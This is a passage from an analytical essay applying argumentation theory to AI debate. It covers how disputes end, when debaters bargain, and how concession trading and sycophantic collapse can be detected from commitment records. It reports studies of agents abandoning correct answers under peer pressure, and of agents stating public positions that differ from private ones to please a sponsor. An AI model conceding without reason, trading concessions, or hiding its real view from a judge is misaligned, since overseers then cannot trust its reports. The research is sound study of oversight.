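### Nine ways for a two-sided dispute to end

Van Laar and Krabbe also worked out how a persuasion dialogue can end when the two parties defend incompatible claims. Each party may keep its claim and still reject the other's, give up its claim and accept the other's, or give up its claim without accepting the other's. Van Laar and Krabbe leave out a fourth option, keeping one's own claim while accepting the other's, because the party would be openly contradicting itself, so three options for each party remain and there are nine possible outcomes.

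| | B keeps its claim | B accepts A's claim | B drops its claim but rejects A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its claim** | Deadlock | Full resolution in favour of A | Partial resolution |
| **A accepts B's claim** | Full resolution in favour of B | Weak resolution | Weak resolution |
| **A drops its claim but rejects B's** | Partial resolution | Weak resolution | Full resolution, with both claims gone |

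The names make sense if we treat the disagreement as two disputes, one about each claim. In a full resolution, the parties end up agreeing about both claims. In a partial resolution, they agree about only one. For example, if B drops its own claim but still rejects A's, they agree that B's claim has failed but still disagree about A's. In a weak resolution, the defender of a claim retracts it while its critic accepts it, so both have changed position and they still don't agree.

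When each party accepts the other's claim, they have nearly swapped positions. This could easily happen in multi-agent debate, where the models all revise their answers at the same time, though it seems unlikely between people.

Deadlock is the natural point for a shift to negotiation, because both parties still have a proposal that they want and further argument seems unlikely to help. If one side has won outright, there is nothing left to negotiate. In the partial and weak outcomes, and when neither claim remains, at least one party no longer has a proposal of its own. Van Laar and Krabbe think deliberation is more suitable then, because the parties need to look for a new proposal.

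Van Laar and Krabbe illustrate deadlock with the Dutch coalition talks of 2012. The Labour Party wanted 18% renewable energy in 2020 and the Liberal Party wanted 14%. The parties settled on 16%. On van Laar and Krabbe's account, parties to such a compromise still prefer their original policies, so their initial disagreement continues even though they have agreed on what to do about it.

A reader can sort the endings of AI debates by comparing the final commitment stores with the table. If both sides in an oversight debate defend their assigned answers until the turns run out, the debate ends in deadlock and the judge decides. If one model retracts its answer and accepts the other's, the debate ends in a full resolution, at least according to the transcript.

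Compromises are harder to classify because persuasion and bargaining can leave identical commitment stores. When the two models settle on a severity of 7, both may retract their original ratings and accept the new one. If each did so because it couldn't answer the criticism of its rating, both claims failed and the models found a third. If each would still defend its original rating, the debate ended in deadlock and the models made a deal. To tell which happened, the reader has to check the moves before the retractions.

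### When debaters may start to bargain

Van Laar and Krabbe argue that parties in a deadlock can have good reasons to negotiate and can switch to negotiating without committing either fallacy. One party has to propose the switch clearly enough that the other can refuse, and both have to remember afterwards that they compromised. Van Laar and Krabbe consider five reasons to negotiate, adapted from the political philosopher Daniel Weinstock, and an objection the other party could raise to each.

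| Reason to negotiate | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| Further argument will achieve nothing, and a deal will achieve something. | No deal may be better than this deal, and some principles are not for sale. |
| It would be wrong to give up the chance to realise part of one's moral aims. | The gains may not be worth the concessions. |
| Neither party can be sure that it sees the whole situation, and a deal may take in more considerations. | Deliberating together would be a better way to take them in. |
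| The result should reflect the views of both parties. | If the debate was unfair, the parties should repair the debate. |
| Compromise builds a community. | A party may prefer a system in which the winner gets to carry out its policy. |

Godden objected to an early version of this argument. He argued that which of two claims has better support isn't something people can trade. His example is a divorcing couple who each say the other is an unfit parent. A mediator gets them to share custody. But shared custody makes sense only if both are fit parents, and the negotiation did nothing to establish that, so any rational third party ought to reject the result.

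In their reply, van Laar and Krabbe agreed that their account covers only practical decisions, but added that such a decision can depend on a factual dispute that the parties can't settle. For example, two parties may share climate goals but disagree about whether a set of measures is enough to reach them. They may still have good reason to adopt some additional measures, because they have to do something. If both parties recognised a judge as completely rational and neutral, they should follow the judge's verdict, but most public controversies have no such judge.

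In *Negotiation as a disagreement management tool*, Castro (2020) writes that "we can trade our desires, not our beliefs." Two lawmakers who disagree about whether human activity causes global warming can only give each other reasons. If they disagree about a carbon tax, one can also offer to support the other's tax cut next week. The carbon tax disagreement is practical in Castro's sense, which requires that the parties have conflicting desires about something they can influence and that they are willing or forced to act on those desires.

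Even then a trade can be unreasonable. Castro describes two doctors in the middle of an operation who disagree about which drug will save the patient. They have to act, but it would make no sense for one to accept the other's drug in return for a favour.

Castro's rule also shows why concession trading can occur in AI debates. A model may be no more able than a person to change a belief in exchange for something, but it can easily write that it accepts a claim. That statement enters its commitment store in the same way as a concession based on evidence or argument.

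In their 2020 reply, Godden and Casey reject the shift for practical disagreements as well. They distinguish pure preferences, such as a taste, from preferences that rest on reasons. People can bargain over pure preferences, but they had nothing to argue about in the first place. When preferences rest on reasons, people can argue about them, and a bargain leaves those reasons unanswered, just as the discount does with the worry about the brakes. On this view, a shift from argument to negotiation is either trivial or a mistake. Godden and Casey conclude that the reasons for shifting typically fail and that van Laar and Krabbe's policy avoids neither fallacy.

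They also think the policy creates two bad incentives. The first is to overstate claims, which they call argumentative overcharge, by analogy with prosecutors who bring excessive charges so that they have something to give up in a plea bargain. In the severity example, a model that thinks the flaw deserves a 7 and expects the other to split the difference has reason to open with a 9. The second is to abandon the discussion. If deadlock entitles a party to bargain, a party with weak arguments and a strong bargaining position can cause one by refusing to concede.

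Van Laar and Krabbe had already answered a related objection from Godden, that any reasons good enough to justify a compromise could have resolved the original dispute. They replied that one reason for a compromise is that the other side won't be persuaded. This can justify settling on 16% renewable energy, but it has no bearing on whether 16% is the best level. Their reply seems to me to describe coalition talks accurately, though it doesn't remove the incentives that Godden and Casey describe.

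The dispute matters less for AI debates about facts, because neither pair of philosophers allows the debaters to trade there. Whether a piece of code is correct is not a practical question, and an oversight debate has a judge. That judge is weaker than the debaters and so is hardly the perfectly rational judge that van Laar and Krabbe imagine, but its weakness makes a deal worse, because the deal removes objections that the judge might not be able to find alone.

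By contrast, two AI agents that have a job to finish but can't agree whether a patch is safe might compromise by releasing it to a small group of users first. Van Laar and Krabbe could accept this if both agents treat it as a compromise and leave their disagreement about safety on the record. The agents would still have an incentive to overstate, and training could strengthen it if an agent's reward depended on how close the compromise came to its opening position.

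### Three marks of a trade

The definitions suggest what a reader should look for. Van Laar and Krabbe describe a conditional offer as a promise to make certain concessions if, and only if, the other party makes certain others. If the other party accepts, the trade should leave three marks in a transcript:

- A debater makes its own concession depend on a concession by the other side.
- The two sides make concessions in opposite directions, usually close together and often on unrelated points.
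- Neither side has a reason for accepting the claim that it concedes.

None of these signs is enough alone. The other party can refuse a conditional offer, as the homeowner did. Two debaters may concede one point each because each has lost one. A concession made without a reason, and with nothing given in return, may be a sign of collapse rather than bargaining.

The patch dialogue had reached O7, with the opponent ahead because the coverage report lists no test that runs the login path. Suppose the opponent also claims that the patch doubles memory use, and the other debater disagrees. They continue as follows.

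| Move | Content | Added to the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| P8 | If you accept that the tests cover the changed code, I will accept that the patch doubles memory use. | Nothing |
| O9 | Agreed. The tests cover the changed code. | The tests cover the changed code. |
| P10 | Then I accept that the patch doubles memory use. | The patch doubles memory use. |

All three marks of bargaining appear in this exchange. P8 is a conditional offer, O9 and P10 are a pair of concessions on unrelated points, and nobody has given a reason for either concession.

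The earlier moves are further evidence of bargaining. In O5, the opponent said that the tests do not cover the changed code, and it hasn't retracted this, so its commitment store now contains both the statement and its denial. The proponent never answered the point about the coverage report. The opponent is still ahead under the in-or-out rule, because it accepted only one premise of P3 in O9, and its attack on P3 in O5 still stands. It gave up a point it was winning, which would be strange if it were responding to an argument.

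In another version, the proponent produces a newer coverage report that does list a login test. The opponent then retracts its objection and concedes that the tests cover the changed code. The concession is the same, but here it follows an answer to O7.

A reader also has to distinguish offers from other sentences that begin with "if". "If you accept that the tests cover the changed code, you should accept that the patch is safe" is an argument about what follows from a claim. "I will accept it if you show me the coverage report" makes a concession depend on evidence, which is what a persuasion dialogue is for. "If you delay the release until tomorrow, I will write the missing test" is a real offer, but like installing the brakes, writing a test that runs the login path would remove the objection. P8 is a trade because the proponent's concession about memory is not evidence about the tests.

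An offer can also refer to the past. The contractor didn't propose an exchange in advance, but said afterwards that it was the owner's turn. An AI debater might write that it has been flexible about memory use and hopes for some flexibility about the tests. A search for the word "if" would miss such an offer.

### Where the marks fail

If we delete P8 from the transcript, O9 and P10 become two bare concessions. The trade may still have happened, since a debater can concede a point in the hope that the other will concede one in return, and the other can understand this without an explicit offer. The unanswered coverage report would still look suspicious. But if the opponent's objection had been weaker, a reader could hardly tell a silent trade from two debaters clearing away minor points, especially if several turns separated the concessions.

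One could look for patterns across many debates, such as whether one side is more likely to concede a point soon after the other has conceded one. This might show that a pair of models tends to trade concessions, but not which particular concessions were trades. The pattern could also have a cause other than bargaining, such as a format in which both sides must list points of agreement before they finish.

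A debater can also give a reason that played no part in its decision to concede. In O9, the opponent could have added that the test suite looks thorough, but this would be a poor reason because it ignores the coverage report. Checking whether a reason answers the debater's own earlier objections is therefore more useful than checking whether the debater gave one.

Offers complicate this check because they contain arguments. In Van Laar and Krabbe's example, a seller who offers a piano for 6,000 euros also implies that the buyer should accept because the piano is worth at least that much to the buyer. A buyer who counters with 5,000 implicitly criticizes this argument and makes a new one. Van Laar and Krabbe call these expediency arguments because they concern whether a deal is good for the other party.

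Suppose the proponent in P8 had added that the opponent would benefit from the deal, because the judge cares more about memory than about tests. A program that looks for reasons would have counted this as a reason, although it supports only accepting the deal and doesn't show that the tests cover the changed code. The third mark therefore has to refer to reasons for the claim itself. Van Laar and Krabbe warn that a speaker can use an expediency argument to disguise pressure, by stating the benefit to the other side but not the offer.

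Some contributions belong to both persuasion and negotiation. In one of van Laar and Krabbe's examples, a group of companies including Siemens, Shell and Heineken published a letter supporting a Dutch climate law with arguments that readers could judge on their merits. The letter also came close to making an offer, because it suggested that the companies would invest more if politicians made a long-term commitment. Van Laar and Krabbe allow an evaluator to apply the standards of persuasion, of negotiation or of both to such a text. If an AI debate is meant to inform a judge, the standards of persuasion should decide, and the reader should label each part of a speech separately.

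### Automatic recognition

No published test seems to measure how well a program can tell the six types of dialogue apart in a transcript. The nearest work, *DICE-BENCH* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tests whether language models can follow a group conversation and work out which software function to call, and with what values. It uses 1,800 artificial conversations, each with a type based on Walton and Krabbe's classification.

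However, Jang and colleagues grouped the dialogue types into three classes and put persuasion, deliberation and negotiation in the same one, so a shift from argument to bargaining would not change the label. They asked GPT-4o to classify the conversations, but only as part of a filter that also rated their quality. The filter removed 30 conversations, but we can't tell from that how often the labels were right.

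Other researchers have built classifiers for dialogues already known to be negotiations. *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History* (2019) uses seven labels for what a speaker is doing, such as proposing a first price, insisting on a price or agreeing. It identifies these with handwritten text patterns and detects fifteen negotiation tactics with a mix of text patterns and simple trained classifiers. Patterns for prices would be of little use in the patch debate, where the debaters trade concessions, not money.

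A negotiation benchmark can avoid the problem by making each move explicit. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI agents bargain over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. Each turn, the agent chose to offer, accept or reject, and wrote its message separately. The best models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, though they differed in how much they gained from it. Models that can do this can presumably also trade concessions in a debate.

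Negotiation and persuasion dialogues have very different standards. Zhang and colleagues scored agents by the share of the available gain they secured. A debater that won an important concession by making a trivial one would score well on that measure, but the same move would count against it in a persuasion dialogue.

For debates, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* describes a test in which models labelled each of 60 utterances as a claim, a "why" question, a reason, another kind of question, a concession or a retraction. The models also saw the two turns before each utterance. None of the labels is for an offer. A labeller using this scheme would have to label P8 as something else, perhaps a claim or a concession, so the labels would not show the clearest sign of the trade. With only two earlier turns, it would also miss the connection between concessions that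 are further apart.

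## What does collapse into agreement look like, and which rules would detect it?

A debater can also give way and get nothing in return, which leaves no offer or matching concession to look for. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of collapse in multi-agent debate, by counting how often agents change their answers. The counts don't show whether an agent had a reason to change, so a reader has to look at the moves to find out.

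### How often agents give way

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran five-round debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mix of the two. Their disagreement collapse rate is based on the questions where the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of those questions on which the agents did not all end up agreeing on the right answer. Without a judge, the rate was 55% to 86% for two agents and 27% to 52% for three.

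The rate also counts debates in which the agents still disagree at the end, so it measures more than collapse. An agent that defends the right answer for five rounds against a stubborn peer raises the rate as much as one that gives in.

Yao and colleagues then looked for a link with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily. They used GPT-5-mini to score each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the setups tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, this score had a correlation of 0.902 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. For judges, its correlation with the collapse rate was 0.639.

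The figure of 0.902 is partly a result of how the two measures were defined. GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and an agent can't abandon a correct answer without changing its response. An agent that never changed its response would score low on both measures.

Yao and colleagues ran a better test of cause and effect when they used prompts to make the agents more or less agreeable, on a scale from 1 to 8. Two Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were highly agreeable, but their accuracy ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87%. The largest gap in any setup was 5.9 points. Sycophancy seems to do harm, but less than the correlation suggests.

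*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted how often debating models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, and then debated for three rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. By round 3, they had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). The rate was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. It may be that no model ever defended the right answer in some of the 469 cases, because the initial disagreements include questions that all three models got wrong in different ways.

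The models ended up agreeing on 97% of the questions, so a user could learn very little from their agreement. Wang and colleagues tried to identify the wrong agreements using the probabilities the models gave each option. They averaged these probabilities, set a cut-off using questions with known answers, and flagged a question if more than one option passed it. This flagged 81.9% of the 586 wrong agreements, including those present from the start. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 correct ones, so most flagged agreements were correct. A simple 95% threshold on the top option's probability did about as well.

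This method looks for doubtful answers rather than unreasoned agreement. The two differ because models can convince each other of a wrong answer with arguments that none of them can fault.

Checks made after a panel has collapsed into agreement may come too late. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, every wrong decision was unanimous by round 3. Switching to a ballot based on verification corrected decisions before the debate but not afterwards.

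Agents don't give way easily in every experiment. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the setup. Forcing a peer to disagree raised the share of changed answers only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Some of this stability could come from questions on which the agents agreed from the start. Still, forced disagreement made one model, Qwen3.8-27B, endorse its earlier position less strongly, but it mostly kept its answer, which is closer to stubbornness than to collapse.

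### Other ways to lose a right answer

A group can lose a right answer without any agent conceding too readily. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard mathematics problems and university-level multiple-choice questions to teams of ten copies of one small model. In the debates, each agent read its nine peers' reasoning before revising its answer. In one control, the agents revised alone, and in another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

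Conformity was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice questions, where its agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. Agreement within the team reached 90.1%, compared with 81.7% when the agents revised alone. The 85.5% includes any adoptions that resulted from a good argument.

Ministral-3-8B behaved differently on the mathematics problems. After reading their peers' answers, its agents abandoned correct answers 70.0% of the time, but they didn't converge on a shared answer. Agreement was 42.3%, compared with 55.2% among agents that revised alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this contextual fragility, meaning that additional text disrupts the model's reasoning regardless of what the text says. The controls partly support this. Teams that read unrelated reasoning got 31.3% of the problems right, compared with 48.3% for teams that revised alone,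 but debating teams did even worse, at 20.7%.

The vote can also discard a right answer. In the same Ministral debates, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Such gaps mean less on multiple-choice questions, where one of ten agents could easily guess the right option.

In dialogue terms, only conformity counts as collapse into agreement, because a fragile agent drops its own answer without accepting its peers' answer, and a vote can go wrong even when no agent has conceded anything. These experiments used small models and identical teammates, so each effect may be much larger or smaller in stronger or more varied groups.

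In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wu, Li and Li (2025) found a similar pattern in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, using logic puzzles about who is lying. Agents in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority corrected themselves at most 34.4% of the time, and one weak model did so only 3.6% of the time. Yet debate raised the share of four-person puzzles that the group solved from 17.3% to 69.3%, so pressure from a majority doesn't always outweigh the benefits of discussion.

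### Agreement on answers without agreement on reasons

Agents can agree on an answer and still disagree about why it is right. In an example from *The Consistency Illusion*, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works. A vote would be unanimous. In a dialogue game, the three agents' commitment stores would contain the same conclusion, but the premises in each store would contradict those in the others.

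*The Consistency Illusion* measures this on two sets of medical questions, MedQA and MedThink-Bench. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered each question, read one another's answers and revised once. For copies that chose the majority answer, a program split each response into steps and matched each step with the closest one in another copy's response. One language model checked whether the matched steps contradicted each other, and another scored how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

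| | Contradictory steps, before and after debate | Similarity, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |

Contradictions and similarity both fell. If the agents had come to share their reasons, similarity should have risen as contradictions fell. *The Consistency Illusion* suggests that agents under pressure to revise deleted the statements they disagreed on without adding shared ones. Its sample transcript of a standard debate shows an extreme case, in which two agents recommend metformin for a patient with diabetes. One says it agrees with the other's reasoning, the other cites the first one's analysis, and neither gives any medical evidence.

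The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity. After debate, no two agents agreed on 15.2% of the MedQA questions and 14.2% of the MedThink-Bench questions. The measurements exclude these questions, which were probably harder than average. If we count every step in them as contradictory, debate ends with more contradictions than independent answering, 18.2% against 10.8% on MedQA and 18.8% against 16.1% on MedThink-Bench. That assumption is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the measured fall could come partly from excluding these questions.

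### The Grounded Debate Protocol

One might try to prevent collapse by telling agents to care about being right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested this with a prompt that promised a payoff for correct answers, and agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, or more often. *The Consistency Illusion* instead restricts what agents may write. Its Grounded Debate Protocol asks for three things:

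- **Claim:** one specific statement that could turn out to be false.
- **Ground:** a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- **Stance:** agreement with a particular claim by another agent, disagreement with it or an extension of it, with a one-sentence justification. An agent that disagrees must name a ground of its own.

Under the protocol, agents give claims and grounds in their first answers and add stances when they revise. They are told not to change an answer just because others disagree, and may switch only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or another agent gives a more compelling ground.

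These rules resemble a small dialogue game. Naming a ground is like the move "*p* since *q*", and agreeing is like conceding. But agents have no way to ask "why", no label for a retraction, and no later round in which to answer a peer's stance. In the worked example, one agent disagrees with another over insulin, and the second replies by "reaffirming" metformin. If the second agent proposed insulin earlier, it has switched to metformin without retracting anything. The protocol is also only a prompt, and the program that reads the labels afterwards doesn't reject responses that break the rules.

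Under the protocol, similarity rose during debate from 0.835 to 0.912 on MedQA and from 0.836 to 0.914 on MedThink-Bench, while contradictions fell slightly. *The Consistency Illusion* combines the two measures into an alignment score and uses it to compare the protocol with standard debate. It reports the difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The protocol's effect was 1.43 on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and 1.99 in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B.

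Some of this effect could come from the shared format, because responses that follow one template look alike. Requiring claims and grounds raised alignment by 0.62 even before the agents had seen each other's answers. Removing the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the transcripts reduced the overall effect by only 6% to 10%, so the labels are not the main cause. But agents that have to respond to a peer's claim will also repeat its vocabulary, and deleting the labels doesn't remove that repetition. The alignment score was high even for pairs of agents that reached different answers, at 0.83 to 0.95 in one check, so it seems to measure shared medical language as well as shared reasons.

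Other checks suggest a smaller improvement. GPT-4o rated the alignment of the agents' reasoning at 4.86 out of 5 under the protocol, compared with 4.50 without it. On MedThink-Bench, agents answering independently covered 88.8% of the reasoning steps experts had written for each question. Standard debate reduced this to 80.2%, and the protocol brought it back up to 85.6%, still below the level without debate.

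*The Consistency Illusion* also classified the 50 least aligned correct answers from each system and dataset. In standard debate, an agent adopted the majority answer with no reasoning steps in 11 cases on MedQA and 15 on MedThink-Bench. The protocol reduced both numbers to zero, almost by definition, because it requires reasoning steps. Cases with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. This may help readers, who can find a contradiction between two stated grounds more easily than one hidden in vague prose.

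None of this made the answers more accurate.

| | Independent vote | Standard debate | Grounded Debate Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen (500 questions) | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen (499 questions) | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama (100 questions) | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy was lower with the protocol than with independent voting in all three tests, by 2.4 points in both Qwen tests and by 6.0 points in the Llama test, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Both were older open models, and stronger models might follow the rules better or gain less from them.

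### A test for a concession without a reason

The protocol specifies when agents may switch. Readers can also use the formal definitions to check afterwards whether a switch had a reason. The following criterion applies Prakken's in-or-out rule to collapse, and no published study seems to have tested it.

Take each concession or retraction, go back to the moment before it, and work out which arguments were in. The move is a suspected collapse if two things are true:

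- The speaker had disputed the claim it now accepts, or had defended the claim it now withdraws.
- No undefeated argument stood against the speaker on that point.

The reader has to judge a concession from the position before it, because conceding a claim adds it to the position, however weak its support. Similarly, in the game that Robinson and colleagues built, a player who concedes the opponent's initial claim ends the dialogue and loses, so the result is the same after a collapse as after a good argument.

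In the patch dialogue, the proponent argued in P3 that the patch is safe because all tests pass and the tests cover the changed code. The opponent replied in O5 that the login path is untested and supported this in O7 with the coverage report. After O7, the opponent was ahead. Here are four ways the dialogue could continue.

| After O7 | Undefeated argument against the speaker who gives way | Verdict |
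|---|---|---|
| The proponent repeats that the patch is safe. The opponent replies, "Good point, I agree." | None, because O5 defeats P3 | Suspected collapse |
| The proponent cites a newer coverage report that lists a login test. The opponent agrees that the patch is safe. | P3, because the new report defeats O7 and leaves O5 without support | Persuasion |
| The proponent retracts its claim that the patch is safe. | O5 | Persuasion |
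| The proponent accepts that the patch is unsafe. | None for this claim, because O5 only shows that the tests are poor evidence | Suspected collapse |

In the first continuation, the opponent gives up a dispute it was winning and says "good point" although the proponent has made no new point. In the last, the proponent had good reason to withdraw its claim but no reason to adopt the opposite one.

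The condition about disputed claims keeps ordinary cooperation from being counted as collapse. In O4, the opponent conceded that all tests pass, although the proponent had given no argument for it. But the opponent had never denied that claim, so the concession doesn't count as collapse.

An unanswered "why *p*?" can also account for retracting *p*, even though a question is not an argument. It can't account for accepting the other side's claim, because a question doesn't support any claim.

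Some arguments are neither clearly defeated nor clearly undefeated. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments in ordinary language, labels each argument in, out or undecided. Suppose one debater says the patch is safe because a senior engineer approved it, and the other says it is unsafe because an equally senior engineer rejected it. If nothing favours either engineer, both arguments are undecided. Each debater could reasonably withdraw its claim, but neither has a reason to adopt the other's.

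Multi-agent debates often begin like this, since every agent arrives with an answer and some reasoning for it. The criterion works poorly there if the reader looks only at what the peers wrote. A new argument counts as "in" until someone attacks it, and agents that all revise at once have had no chance to attack anything, so even a peer's bad argument would justify a switch. The reader should therefore count the agent's own first argument as an objection to its peers' answers. To switch properly, the agent must then say what was wrong with that argument or why a peer's argument is stronger, much as the Grounded Debate Protocol requires.

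The closest published measurement comes from Wu and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. They treated an agent as rational if it followed an argument rated 3 or 4, whether its own or a peer's. Rational agents reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while most of the rates for irrational agents were below 55%. This is not very surprising, because sound arguments nearly always lead to the right answer in a logic puzzle with one solution. The ratings also reflect DeepSeek-R1's judgment of soundness, whereas the dialogue criterion depends on whether anyone defeated the argument in the debate.

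### False alarms and missed collapses

A debater may concede long after hearing the argument that persuaded it. Suppose the proponent produces the newer coverage report, the two spend several turns on memory use, and the opponent then agrees that the patch is safe. A program that compared each concession only with the previous turn would flag this one, but the criterion doesn't, because the argument from the report is still undefeated.

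A debater that changes its mind about its own objection is harder to judge. After O7, the opponent might reread the original coverage report and notice that the report lists the login test under another name. If the opponent just writes that the patch is safe, the criterion flags the concession, because O5 still appears to defeat P3. The opponent can avoid the flag by first retracting its statement that the login path is untested and explaining the mistake. P3 is then undefeated, which gives the opponent a reason to concede.

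This exception for self-correction is necessary but easy to abuse. A sycophantic debater can write "I misread the report" as easily as "good point". The reader has to check the report to see whether the claim is true, and many debates have no such document.

Models may also find an error in reasoning that they don't show, and then state only the new answer. To estimate how often agents change their answers without peer influence, researchers can have them revise alone, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) also compares how agents respond when they see only their peers' answers and when they see the reasoning too. An agent that switches after seeing only answers can't have followed a peer's argument, though it may have rechecked its own work. If agents switched equally often in both conditions, the peers' reasoning probably didn't cause the switches. Such experiments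 can estimate how many flagged concessions are false alarms, but they can't identify which ones.

The criterion can also miss a collapse, because the record may contain a good argument for the conclusion a debater accepts even though the debater gave way for another reason. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, show how far a public position can depend on the audience. They put ten models into workplace, political and academic roles and asked for two statements at each turn, one public and one that the other participant would supposedly never see. The positions in the two statements normally differed about 3% of the time, but this rose to about 40% when the prompt gave an agent a reason to please the other participant, such as a debt to a sponsor.

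The rate varied widely between models. When the reason was a past relationship, it was 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, an agent publicly supported a promotion but said off the record that the evidence for it was still insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the private statement as the model's real belief, since it is also an answer to a prompt. But if the other participant had made an unanswered argument for the promotion, the public transcript would have passed the test.

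## What does a record of commitments reveal about a debater?

A reader needs an accurate record of what a debater was defending to tell whether it later conceded a point in exchange for something or gave it up without a reason. Hamblin's commitment store is the simplest such record. Wells and Reed explain that retracting a statement only removes it from the speaker's store, while denying it adds the opposite statement. A debater who denies an earlier claim without retracting it is therefore committed to both the claim and its opposite.

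### A short transcript with three faults

Suppose two AI debaters disagree about whether a company could recover its files if its server crashed. The company makes a backup every night.

| Move | Content | Added to the proponent's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The company can restore every file, since its backups are complete and nobody has changed a file since the last one. | The company can restore every file. The backups are complete. Nobody has changed a file since the last backup. |
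| O2 | Why are the backups complete? | Nothing |
| P3 | They are complete since the log shows that the backup job finished every night. | The log shows that the job finished every night. |
| O4 | The backups miss some files, since the job skips any file that is open. | Nothing |
| P5 | It skips hardly any, since the staff close their files at night and edit them in the morning, as they did today. | The job skips hardly any files. The staff close their files at night. They edited files this morning. |
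| O6 | The company would still lose the payroll file, since that file is always open. | Nothing |
| P7 | The payroll file is easy to rebuild, so the company can restore everything that matters. | The payroll file is easy to rebuild. The company can restore everything that matters. |

The proponent contradicts itself by saying in P1 that nobody has changed a file since the last backup and in P5 that the staff edited files this morning. The opponent can point to the two entries without knowing anything about the company. In one of Hamblin's games, the opponent could then use the move "resolve" to force the proponent to retract one of the two statements. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives a comic example in which a man who claims never to answer questions retreats to "Well, sometimes" after having to admit that he has just answered one.

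The proponent also shifts from defending "every file" to defending "everything that matters" without saying so. The two claims are consistent, because the first implies the second. But the proponent never retracted the first, so it is still in the commitment store, and the opponent can ask the proponent to defend or retract it. A judge who remembered only P7 might give the proponent credit for defending a much weaker claim than the one in dispute.

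The third fault is harder to find because the store records words and not meanings. In P1, "complete" has to mean that the backups contain every file, or nothing would follow about restoring them. In P3, it only means that the job ran to the end. The store has a single entry, "The backups are complete", which the log seems to support, so a reader has to compare the two places where the proponent uses that entry.

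According to Uckelman, some medieval logicians let the Respondent "draw distinctions", that is, clear up an ambiguity in the Opponent's statement. Under Walter Burley's rules, a Respondent who had agreed to uphold "Marcus is running" did not have to grant "Tully is running", even if Marcus and Tully were the same man, unless the participants had established that they were. A program that compared only the wording of entries would similarly miss contradictions between differently worded statements.

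*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a debating agent that looks for such faults in everything the opponent has said so far. A prompted language model rewrites the opponent's statements as simple formulas such as Cause(A, B), joins these into a chain of reasoning, and lists the contradictions and unsupported assumptions. It does this without a theorem prover, so a contradiction on the list could be a misreading. Software that updates commitment stores from free text could misread statements in the same way.

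### When silence counts as agreement

Prakken explains that a claim in Mackenzie's game DC commits the hearer as well as the speaker, and that the hearer can end this commitment only by challenging the claim. In the backup debate, the opponent would be committed from P1 onwards to the statement that nobody has changed a file, because O2 challenges only the completeness of the backups. Under this rule, the record shows when a debater lets a claim pass and later behaves as if it had never accepted it.

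In DC, a challenge also ends the challenger's assumed agreement with a claim and commits the other player to it. The game records the challenge itself as well, which blocks circular arguments. If one player has asked "why *p*?" and then "why *q*?", the other can't answer the second question with *p*.

DC also limits a player's ability to challenge things they are already bound to accept. If a player asks "why *p*?" when their own commitments imply *p* in one step, the other player can demand that they either accept *p* or retract one of those commitments. For example, *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" imply *q* in one step, but not *r*. Mackenzie chose this limit because real speakers have limited powers of reasoning, but it lets a contradiction several steps away go unnoticed.

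Treating silence as consent seems too harsh for most AI debates. A debater with a word limit may have room to answer only the most important of ten claims, and its opponent could even make extra claims to exploit that limit. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used a milder version, in which one of the five judging criteria was whether debaters had dropped arguments they should have answered.

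### The price of a retraction

Hamblin's players can retract commitments indefinitely, and Krabbe explains why this is a problem. A debater could admit that a witness is trustworthy, wait until its opponent has built an argument on the admission, and then doubt the witness. The opponent's argument would be wasted, and the same could happen to its next one. But forbidding retractions would be worse, because no dispute could be resolved, and a debater who never retracts anything, even when faced with a good argument, is hardly reasonable.

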